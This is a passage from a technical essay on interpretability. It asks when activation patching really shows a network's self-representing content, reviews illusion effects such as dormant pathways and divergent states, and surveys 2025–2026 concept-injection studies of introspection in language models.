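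This reasoning assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents. In our model, R depends on F and controls the display. If the display means "my state is at 0.8", this role is a reason to think that R is about the state. If the display means "the obstacle is at 0.8", R could just be a second representation of the obstacle. As with networks A and B, we can't use interventions to determine which of these the display means, so we would need some other reason to interpret it as a self-report.

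Geiger and colleagues also argue that whether something counts as a misrepresentation can depend on which model we prefer. Suppose R matches F on every input except one. On the two-variable model, the state misrepresents itself on that input. But we could write a more accurate model that builds that exception into R, and on that model there would be no error. They suggest that the first model might still explain more if it is simpler, or if the larger system tends to correct the odd output. A same-order theorist may find this unsatisfying, since whether a conscious state is wrong about itself presumably doesn't depend on which model we find more useful.

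Another problem is that choosing new coordinates can make a variable appear to do something that no single part of the network does. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a circuit that computes directly from four inputs whether two pairs both match or both differ. It also records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses this record. With suitable new coordinates, the circuit still implements a step-by-step algorithm in which the first comparison helps to determine the answer. But to change that comparison, the experimenter has to change both the record and the way the circuit computes its answer.

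Geiger and colleagues discuss a more general result that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. If there are no limits on how we redescribe a network, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task, provided the network is large enough and its layers preserve nearly all the information they receive. The required descriptions can be extremely complicated, and Sutter and colleagues had trouble finding them despite proving that they exist. Even so, the result means that finding F and R under some description is very weak evidence. The sum and the difference are more convincing because they are simple functions of the activations.

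Geiger and colleagues accept that even the complicated cases count as implementing an algorithm, but doubt that these cases explain much, because they think a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new situations. If the child has a general way of comparing pairs, it should also work for arrows pointing up or down. To test R, an experimenter could find its directions using obstacles in daylight and then repeat the swaps at night, or replace the display with a spoken report. Correct predictions would then be good evidence that R is a real working part of the network, although a second copy of the obstacle reading could pass the same test.

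## When is an apparent separation produced by the patch itself?

A patch can create a separation that doesn't exist when the network runs normally. Suppose a search through a network's activations finds a direction that seems to carry R, the state's reflexive content, and patching along it changes the display but not the brake's behavior. The patch may have produced this separation, so the result may not be the evidence a same-order theorist needs.

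### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

so the network simply returns x. The first neuron varies with the input, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on every input. Only the third carries the signal.

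With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h1 alone has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching h2 alone replaces 0 with 0. But patching along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 would also give 5, but the patch along the combined direction leaves h3 unchanged.

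The same neurons can be placed in the car, with the brake reading only h3 and the display showing 2 × h2 + h3. The obstacle is at 0.2 in the base run and 0.8 in the source run, so the same kind of patch gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the car drives on while displaying 0.8. The two-variable model from the last section predicts this result when an experimenter sets R alone, and it would predict correctly for every pair of runs. In ordinary driving, however, the brake and the display both depend on h3, and the display has no separate record to read.

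Patching F and R together from different runs would expose the mistake. If the experimenter also sets h3 to 0.6, the model predicts that the display will still show 0.8, but the display shows 2 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just as John is giving something to someone, the model supplies "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads record the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this record to pick the other name. Between these two sets of heads is a block of 3,072 neurons that seemed to contribute almost nothing. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in this block along which patching reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Patching the whole block strengthened the preference by 8 per cent.

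The weights that read this block turn its 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on later layers. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent, although the removed part had no effect by itself. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

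Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the ignored part can also make a genuine direction look illusory. In the three-neuron network, h3 carries the signal, but raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of h3 also has an ignored part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5.

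The size of this drop depends on leaving the remaining vector short. Wu and colleagues expected that stretching it to unit length would make the drop larger, but in this network stretching restores the full effect, and the output is 5. The test still can't distinguish the two directions, because the illusory direction then passes too. Without stretching, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20 per cent, so the test wrongly favours the illusory direction.

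The comparison with the whole block is better evidence, since it doesn't require dividing up a direction. But the block may still contain two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that similar directions exist in every such block between two components that communicate.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. But the preference can fall by a large percentage when the model's behaviour has hardly changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50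 per cent.

The dispute between Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) and Wu and colleagues is partly about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues agree that the phenomenon will be common but regard it as a fact about how networks represent things. A dormant pathway is a real finding about what a network could be made to do. But a same-order theorist's claim is about what a state represents when nobody is patching it, and a pathway that only the patch activates doesn't support that claim.

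### States that never normally occur

A patch can put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself, and one result is that a dormant pathway becomes active. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that enough swaps of coordinates between normal states will always produce an abnormal state, unless the normal states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. For example, if all of a network's normal states lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They also found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produced abnormal states in real models.

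It is hard to test whether F and R are separate without producing an abnormal state. If a state always represents itself accurately, R equals F in every normal state, so any patch that makes them differ produces an abnormal one. In the sum-and-difference example, there may be no input that produces the patched state (6, −2).

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence from what they call "pernicious" divergence. A change v to the activations h is harmless to the next layer's computation if the weights W ignore it:

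W(h + v) = Wh

A change can be harmless if it doesn't affect anything the network does afterwards. For example, if later layers depend only on whether an activation is positive or negative, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect on them.

Pernicious divergence activates parts of the network that are normally inactive. One example is a small network with three units that classifies inputs as A or B, answering A if any unit is active. Normal A inputs activate the first unit or the second, and normal B inputs activate none. The experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between A states and B states. This produces the expected answer, but for one of the B inputs it does so only by activating the third unit, which no normal input activates. The experiment therefore reveals little about how the network normally recognises an A.

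A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network receives a context signal and can answer C. Without the patch, it never answers C when the signal is below 1. After the patch, it still answers A when the signal is 0.7 but answers C when it is 0.8. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would miss the change.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. This is particularly true of claims about self-representation. Suppose a state represents all of its own activations, as on SOMT1, the version of Kriegel's theory in which a state is identical with its representation. A change that later layers ignore is harmless to a claim about behaviour, but it still changes what the state represents, so it can't be treated as harmless to a claim about reflexive content.

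Self-monitoring creates another difficulty, because a monitor may be supposed to detect abnormal states. Suppose the car has a circuit that lights a warning whenever its internal state is unusual. The circuit is inactive on every normal input and active after some patches, so it meets Grant and colleagues' definition of a hidden pathway. But the warning would be correct, and the circuit would be doing its normal job. The same ambiguity affects experiments in which language models seem to detect changes to their activations.

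The circuit has nothing to detect unless the experimenter uses abnormal states, but then a warning may be hard to tell from a side effect. The experimenter can control for this by trying other patches that make the state equally abnormal but shouldn't change R. If the display moves to 0.9 only when the experimenter tries to set R to 0.9, a general alarm is an unlikely explanation, though a dormant pathway might still be responsible.

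Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence by changing how they search for a subspace. They average the normal states that have the values the patch is supposed to produce, then penalise patched states for being far from that average. In a simulated task, this reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Searches that produced less divergence also tended to work better on classes outside their training set. However, a hidden pathway may still be active even when divergence is smaller.

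Separating F from R with this method would be difficult. To set F to 0.2 and R to 0.9, the experimenter would need normal states with those values, and a state that is always right about itself never has them. If the network sometimes misrepresents itself without intervention, those mistakes would be especially valuable because they would show what a normal mismatch looks like.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

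Even if every patched state were normal, the experimenter would still have to decide how to translate activations into F and R. The last section mentioned a theorem about what happens when there are no limits on this translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove it under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite pieces of text are.
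2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task can be made to fit the network perfectly by some translation, at least for swaps of values that real inputs produce. Roughly, this is because the activations contain enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and set the activations to produce it.

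If driving on while displaying 0.9 counts as a possible output, the theorem doesn't apply to network A, because no value of h produces that output and the third assumption fails. A state with thousands of activations might satisfy all five assumptions. If it does, the model with separate variables for F and R would fit perfectly under one translation, and a model whose display reads F directly would fit perfectly under another, so a perfect fit would be no reason to prefer the first model.

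Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, and used it to look for an algorithm that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They got near-perfect accuracy on language models with random weights, including two small models that can't do the task even after training. So in practice the fifth assumption isn't always necessary.

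Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, removes much of this freedom. On a model with 410 million parameters, linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own improvement at the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it non-linearly. A linear search could therefore miss a real R. It could also find a false one, since the misleading direction in the three-neuron car is linear. Sutter and colleagues note that linear translations sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task.

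Testing on new cases helps. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translations had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Their theorem shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn one that works on new inputs.

### When a part does more than the whole

A linear direction can also appear to have too large an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigate why patching a learned part of a state often changes the output more than patching the whole state.

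Their explanation is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose that going from the base to the source moves a state one unit east, and that the display rises by 1 for each unit the state moves east or north. Copying the whole state raises the display by 1. Patching only along a direction 22.5 degrees north of east raises it by 1.207, because this moves the state north as well as east. Patching only along the perpendicular direction lowers the display by 0.207, because this moves the state as far south as the first patch moves it north. The two effects add up to 1, the effect of copying the whole state.

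Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the output responds approximately linearly. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposite effect. This opposite effect comes entirely from how the experimenter divided the state. An experimenter who called the part R and the rest F might wrongly conclude that F suppresses the self-report.

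Distributed alignment search usually favours such directions because its standard training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding patches that make the desired answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models. They first patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. The learned directions had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to match the true effect instead of maximising the effect, the median result was within about 3 per cent of the true effect.

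Earlier in the network, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six smaller models. When one model judged a film review, copying the whole state at the word "cherished" moved the answer by 0.09 of the full effect, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86. Holding attention fixed removed 89 per cent of the learned direction's effect, so most of that effect came from changes in how strongly later words attended to other words.

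A large effect on the display is therefore weak evidence that R matters much in normal operation. A search that rewards changes in the display and penalises changes in braking will presumably favour directions that make the two look more separate than they are.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state won't catch every misleading patch. In the three-neuron car, the misleading patch changes the display by exactly as much as copying the whole state. A larger effect than the whole state's doesn't always mean that a direction is wrong, either. Makelov and colleagues found another direction in GPT-2 Small, this time in the residual stream, which they considered faithful to the model's computation. Patching it reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for patching the whole state at that point.

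### Checking a claimed split

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, either alone or together with another part of the same layer. If the learned effect is larger, researchers should attribute the excess to the training objective. If copying the whole state has no detectable effect, the learned effect isn't evidence that the network normally uses that place. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed.

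Researchers can also check which components write to a direction and which read from it when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream. The heads that record the position of the repeated name write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This check would expose the false split in the three-neuron car, because nothing writes to h2.

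Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether a patch activates units that are normally silent. They also recommend reporting how far patched states are from normal ones and repeating the patches in different contexts, which for a claim about F and R would mean varying the obstacles, speeds and kinds of display. Wu and colleagues add that a search should be trained on many examples and tested on others. A direction trained on a single pair of runs may only reproduce the source's answer.

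Even with good tests, researchers can get a misleading score by stopping when the results look favourable or by reporting only the best of many subspaces. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a statistical method for avoiding this. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions their claim covers and how often each should occur. They then score each test between 0 and 1 and estimate the average score. If they fix the number of tests in advance, a standard formula gives the number they need:

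n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the permitted chance of being wrong. A margin of 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence requires 738 tests.

This guarantee no longer holds if the researchers keep checking the results and stop when they like them. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give a range after every test, with a 95 per cent chance that all the ranges contain the true average. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler betting against each possible average. If an average is correct, the gambler betting against it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying their money by 20, so the method rules out an average once its gambler has done so.

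Asiaee applied this to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help it complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Restoring their normal activations after changing the prompt recovered about 97 per cent of the original behaviour on average. The betting method needed 102 tests to certify that the true average was at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,875 for a simpler method. Researchers can also run more of their tests on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they weight the results to match the original claim. If they compare 100 subspaces, a simple correction is to allow each a hundredth of the total chance of error.

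The choice of interventions can matter more than the precision of the estimate. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a compressed version of it while swapping some of their internal values. The two agreed 98.4 per cent of the time when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 55.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

The same problem would arise with F and R. Suppose there are ten possible distances, and the two-variable model is right when F and R agree but wrong when they disagree. The model will be right in 10 per cent of tests if the experimenter chooses the two values independently, and in 95 per cent if the experimenter makes them agree that often. Both figures could be certified, but the second would be almost no evidence about whether F and R are separate.

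Asiaee says that the method only estimates a score reliably and can't establish that the simpler model has the right causal structure. In the three-neuron car, every patch that sets R alone gives the predicted braking and display. If the test used only those patches, the method would therefore certify the false split, and running more of them would only narrow the certified range.

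## What do experiments that alter a language model's activations and ask it to report show?

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have altered language models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed anything. None of these experiments involves a state known to represent itself. The experimenter changes the activations at one layer, and the model's answer comes from later layers and usually later words, so the report is separate from the state it describes. This is the arrangement that a higher-order theory describes, or at most SOMT4, on which one part of a state represents another. The experiments are still the closest evidence available, and they should be easier to interpret than edits to network A, because a report that is separate from its target can be wrong about it.

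### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, developed the main method, concept injection, on the company Anthropic's Claude models. To get an activation pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted its average activations for other words. This leaves a vector v that roughly stands for bread. The injection adds some multiple of v to the activations h at one layer:

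h′ = h + αv

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection, of strength α, began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy. The report is true.
2. Grounding. The report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. If a model calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to, the report is accurate but not grounded.
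3. Internality. The influence runs inside the model. A model that notices it keeps writing about bread, and infers that somebody has tampered with it, doesn't meet this criterion.
4. Metacognitive representation. The model represents the fact that it is in the state before or while reporting it. Stimulating the right neurons might make a model finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", even if nothing in the model had registered such a thought beforehand.

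The fourth criterion is close to what higher-order theories require, and Lindsey doesn't test it directly. The yes-or-no question is supposed to provide indirect evidence. A vector for bread may push a model towards the word "bread", but to answer "yes" the model apparently has to register that something is unusual.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting the injection and then naming the concept on about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network) and the most effective strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false positives, and models trained only to predict text did no better with injections than without them.

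The effect depended heavily on the vector and the question. Random vectors produced no detections until they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. When Lindsey asked just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspective awareness.

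Another of Lindsey's experiments tests a report about the past more directly. Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for bread to the activations before that word, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say it, and sometimes made up a reason. Adding the vector after the word had no such effect. A general bias towards bread wouldn't explain this difference, so the answer seems to depend on the model's earlier activations.

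### Two routes to a correct report

Changing a state looks like an obvious way to test whether a report is grounded in it. But the intervention may produce a correct report by another route. Suppose a developer trains a model to take more risks, and the model then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training might have changed the model's attitude to risk and separately taught it to describe itself that way. This is causal bypassing, and two small diagrams show how it differs from the case the experimenter wants:

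grounded report: intervention → state → report

causal bypassing: state ← intervention → report

In both cases, the state changes and the model's report is correct. In the second case, the model would have given the same report even if something had stopped the state from changing.

Naming an injected concept is particularly easy to explain by bypassing. The vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in almost anything the model writes, so a model that has already said "yes" may then say "bread" without identifying anything. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrate on detection in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

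Noticing the injection is better evidence. The vector for bread has nothing to do with injections, so it has no obvious direct route to the answer "yes", though there may be a less obvious one. Somebody who badly wants to talk about sailing and is asked "Did you dream last night? If so, what about?" might say yes and invent a dream about sailing. Their wish explains the "yes", whether or not they remember any dream. Similarly, an injected vector might incline a model to bring up bread, and answering "yes" would let it do so.

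Lindsey tested this explanation by adding an instruction to the question: "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice." A model inclined to mention bread could now do so after saying no. The model still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials (18 per cent). This counts against the explanation, but the result is compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 31 per cent, so the test could have missed a sizeable drop.

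### How bypassing differs from the vehicle-target confound

Causal bypassing and the vehicle-target confound both prevent an experimenter from attributing a report to what a state represents, but for nearly opposite reasons. In causal bypassing, the intervention affects the report without going through the target, whereas in the vehicle-target confound it necessarily affects the target.

Suppose the tool that sets h in the imaginary car also sends a stray signal to the display. The display shows 0.9, but it would do so even if it weren't connected to h. This is bypassing. A better tool would prevent it, and the experimenter could detect it by cutting the connection between h and the display. But in network A, even a perfect tool wouldn't show whether h's content about itself had any effect on the display.

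Ruling out bypassing therefore doesn't remove the confound. The injection experiments mostly avoid it because the report isn't part of the state that the experimenter alters. A model injected with "bread" can report "apple", a kind of mismatch that network A could never produce.

### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

A language model scores every candidate for the next word and converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, which makes "YES" about 2 per cent likely if those are the only two options. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the difference by 3.19 on average. *Detecting the Disturbance* reports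 a detection accuracy of 97.3 per cent in this condition, after subtracting the model's initial preference for "NO".

They then used the same injections with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the same condition, the gap rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The injection had pushed the model towards "YES" regardless of the question.

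Lindsey had also used unrelated questions as a control and found no increase in "yes" answers. But the blog post *Introspection or entropy?* points out that counting answers can miss a shift in the logits. If the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit starts at −10, raising it by 3 leaves the probability of "yes" below 0.1 per cent. If it starts at −2, the same increase raises the probability from 12 to 73 per cent. The same shift could therefore change the model's answer to a detection question it is fairly unsure about, but not its answer to a question about a flat Earth.

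The post compared the two kinds of question in 14 open-weight models. The average difference between the shifts was again close to zero, but individual models varied widely, from +4.14 in one Qwen model to −2.83 in another. A uniform push towards "yes" can't explain this variation. The post suggests instead that injections mostly make a model less sure of its answer, which moves the gap towards zero from either side. Some models did move towards "no" on questions whose correct answer was "yes", but others didn't. *Introspection or confusion?* similarly attributes the effect in small models to noise.

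Larger open models seem to behave differently. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured how strongly each layer of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B favoured "yes" over "no". Injections generally made "yes" less likely on unrelated factual questions, but on the detection question they made it more likely in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even on trials where the model ultimately answered "no". Noise or a general preference for "yes" wouldn't explain that contrast.

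Hahami and colleagues also tested their small model on tasks where a preference for "yes" wouldn't help. They showed it ten sentences, injected a vector into one, and asked which one. It was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. When they injected vectors of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers. The model was clearly using something about the altered activations, but it may not have represented them as altered. An injection into sentence 7, for example, might just make later attention heads attend more to that sentence, making "7" the most likely answer.

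### Noticing an injection without knowing what it was

*Introspection or entropy?* also describes a concept-mismatch test. The model had to answer "YES" or "NO" when asked whether it detected a thought about a particular concept, such as oceans. The injected vector was either the one for oceans or one for a very different concept, such as masquerades. If the model could tell what the experimenter had injected, the matching vector should have moved it further towards "YES" than the mismatched one. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the 14 models.

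The post takes this as evidence that the models fail Lindsey's criteria of internality and metacognitive representation. That seems too strong, since a model could detect an injection without identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this is roughly what the larger models do. They injected 821 concepts at many layers. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported detecting an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. Neither model gave a false positive in the control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

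Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (about 75 per cent) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald reason that if the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses would be related to it. But they told the grader to accept related guesses as correct, such as "cold" for "snow", which weakens the argument because the remaining wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated. How often Qwen said "apple" still suggests that it often lacked useful information about the concept and gave a default noun.

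Their other experiments provide better evidence, because they affect detection and naming differently:

- In the usual conversation, the model replies "Ok." to the explanation of the experiment. Replacing this with the concept itself, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason, raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points. It raised detection by at most 11.4.
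- Stopping the injection before the model began its answer hardly changed how often Qwen claimed a detection. With injections in the later half of the network, however, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35.

These results are what we would expect if the vector gradually pulled the answer towards the injected concept, so much of the naming is probably causal bypassing.

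Some of the detection was spurious as well. Lederman and Mahowald showed the models a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether somebody had injected a thought into that model. At many layers, an injection made the models say yes about the other model as often as about themselves. They had no evidence about the other model, so at these layers the "yes" may only be a reaction to questions of this kind. Or they might have registered something odd in their own processing and attributed it to the wrong model. At one of the layers where detection looked more genuine, in 29 per cent of trials Qwen still claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16 per cent it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, which leaves a smaller effect that the controls don't explain.

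*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on one of the same models. The choice of layers may explain the disagreement. The replication tried layers 70, 84, 90 and 100, whereas Lederman and Mahowald's detection rate for Llama was highest at layer 30 (31.7 per cent) and lowest at layer 70 (4.3 per cent). The post instead suggests that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training. Macar and colleagues agree that it comes mostly from post-training.

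A model may also hold more information about an injection than it first reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about it. The vector could then affect the answer only through what the model had stored while processing the earlier text. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected 0.3 per cent of injections at first, but 39.9 per cent when the prompt accurately explained how a model might introspect. False positives rose by 0.6 per cent. The model's responses also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected.

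This rules out the possibility that a vector still active during the answer supplied the word. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of the concept could persist in the stored activations and later make the word more likely, without the model recognising them as traces of an injection. The stored traces would then be another bypass, with a delayed effect.

### Reports that follow the prompt

A report might depend more on the prompt than on the state it is supposed to describe. Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, starts from a mathematical point. Suppose one mechanism answers each prompt by reading the model's hidden state. As long as the intervention stays the same, another mechanism could give the same reports with the same frequencies by responding to the prompt alone. Networks A and B are similarly hard to tell apart, but an experimenter can distinguish these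 two mechanisms by varying the hidden state and the prompt separately.

Konrad steered three open models towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded how they answered 20 questions. The unsteered models then had to predict what they would say if they were steered towards, for instance, joy. Some prompts included misleading examples, such as answers the model had given when steered towards anger. Konrad scored each prediction by how many content words it shared with the two answers:

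source pull = similarity to the anger answer − similarity to the joy answer

A positive score means the prediction was closer to the misleading examples. Without examples, the models' average scores were between −0.025 and −0.012. With four misleading examples, they rose to 0.030 for Qwen, 0.044 for Gemma and 0.114 for Llama. The score also depended on how the examples were labeled. When Gemma had to state falsely that the examples came from the state in question, its score was 0.094, compared with −0.016 when it stated correctly that they came from a different one.

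Even without misleading examples, the models barely favoured the right answer, since an answer actually produced by steering towards joy would score between about −0.75 and −0.96. The models also weren't being steered when they made their predictions, so they had no altered state to inspect. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how models predict their own behaviour than about whether they can detect changes in their activations.

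### An injection or a strange prompt?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning the model must represent something about another of its own representations.

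Singh and colleagues argue that an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues doesn't meet the condition of privileged access. In that experiment, a language model learned from examples to sort sentences into two classes that the researchers defined using the model's own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only the input words could match the model. When they defined the classes by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common class.

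Detecting a concept injection requires privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But in Lindsey's experiment, "somebody altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. The models might therefore have been doing anomaly detection, registering that something was unusual without registering that it was an injection.

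Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition to separate these possibilities. They left the activations alone, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it up constantly. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only that there was or wasn't an injection, it claimed one on 11 per cent of trials with a real injection, 49 per cent of gaslight trials, and none of the trials with neither.

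In another version, the models could also answer that somebody had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers, in per cent:

| What the experimenter did | "Neither" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

After a real injection, the model attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. Still, it answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so it was at least somewhat sensitive to the difference. The results varied widely between concepts, and other models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B split its answers almost evenly, and Qwen2.5-72B nearly always answered "neither".

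The bottom row of the table makes the test harder to interpret. The manipulated prompt contained an explicit instruction to talk about a concept, so the model could have found the right answer by reading the prompt. It still chose "neither" more than half the time. Perhaps it misunderstood the question, or didn't regard an explicit instruction as manipulation. Either would lower its score without showing anything about introspection.

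The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues used the layer at which each model detected injections most accurately. For Llama 3.1 70B, this was layer 2 in the main version of the experiment. A vector added that early goes through nearly all the same processing as the words in the prompt, so its effects may resemble those of an unusual prompt. Lindsey's injections worked best much later in the network.

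Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models can introspect. A genuine monitor might represent the model's state without representing whether a prompt or an injection caused it. Passing the test wouldn't be strong evidence of introspection either. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might detect injections reliably, but it would be like the gauge in network B, which responds to h without making h represent itself.

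### Does detecting a change count as introspection?

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that anomaly detection isn't an alternative to introspection. They adopt Lindsey's functional criteria, which concern how a report depends on the model's internal states. Under these criteria, a model that detects a change in its own activations has introspective access if its report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't translate the change directly into words.

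They gave a model ten words and asked it to identify the one whose activations they had altered, or to answer "none". They scored only the first thing the model produced, so it couldn't infer anything from its own answer. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B identified the right one 54 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44 per cent and Gemma 3 12B 66 per cent. When no word's activations had been altered, Qwen and Gemma answered "none" in nearly 90 per cent of trials, and Llama in 63 per cent.

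Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. With the words numbered in order, the models located the random vectors less than 7 per cent of the time, compared with 48 to 84 per cent for concepts, and reported changes no more often than without an injection. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large enough disturbance. The comparison somewhat favours the concepts, because they kept the concepts that each model located best and tuned the layer and strength to concept vectors, but didn't select the random vectors.

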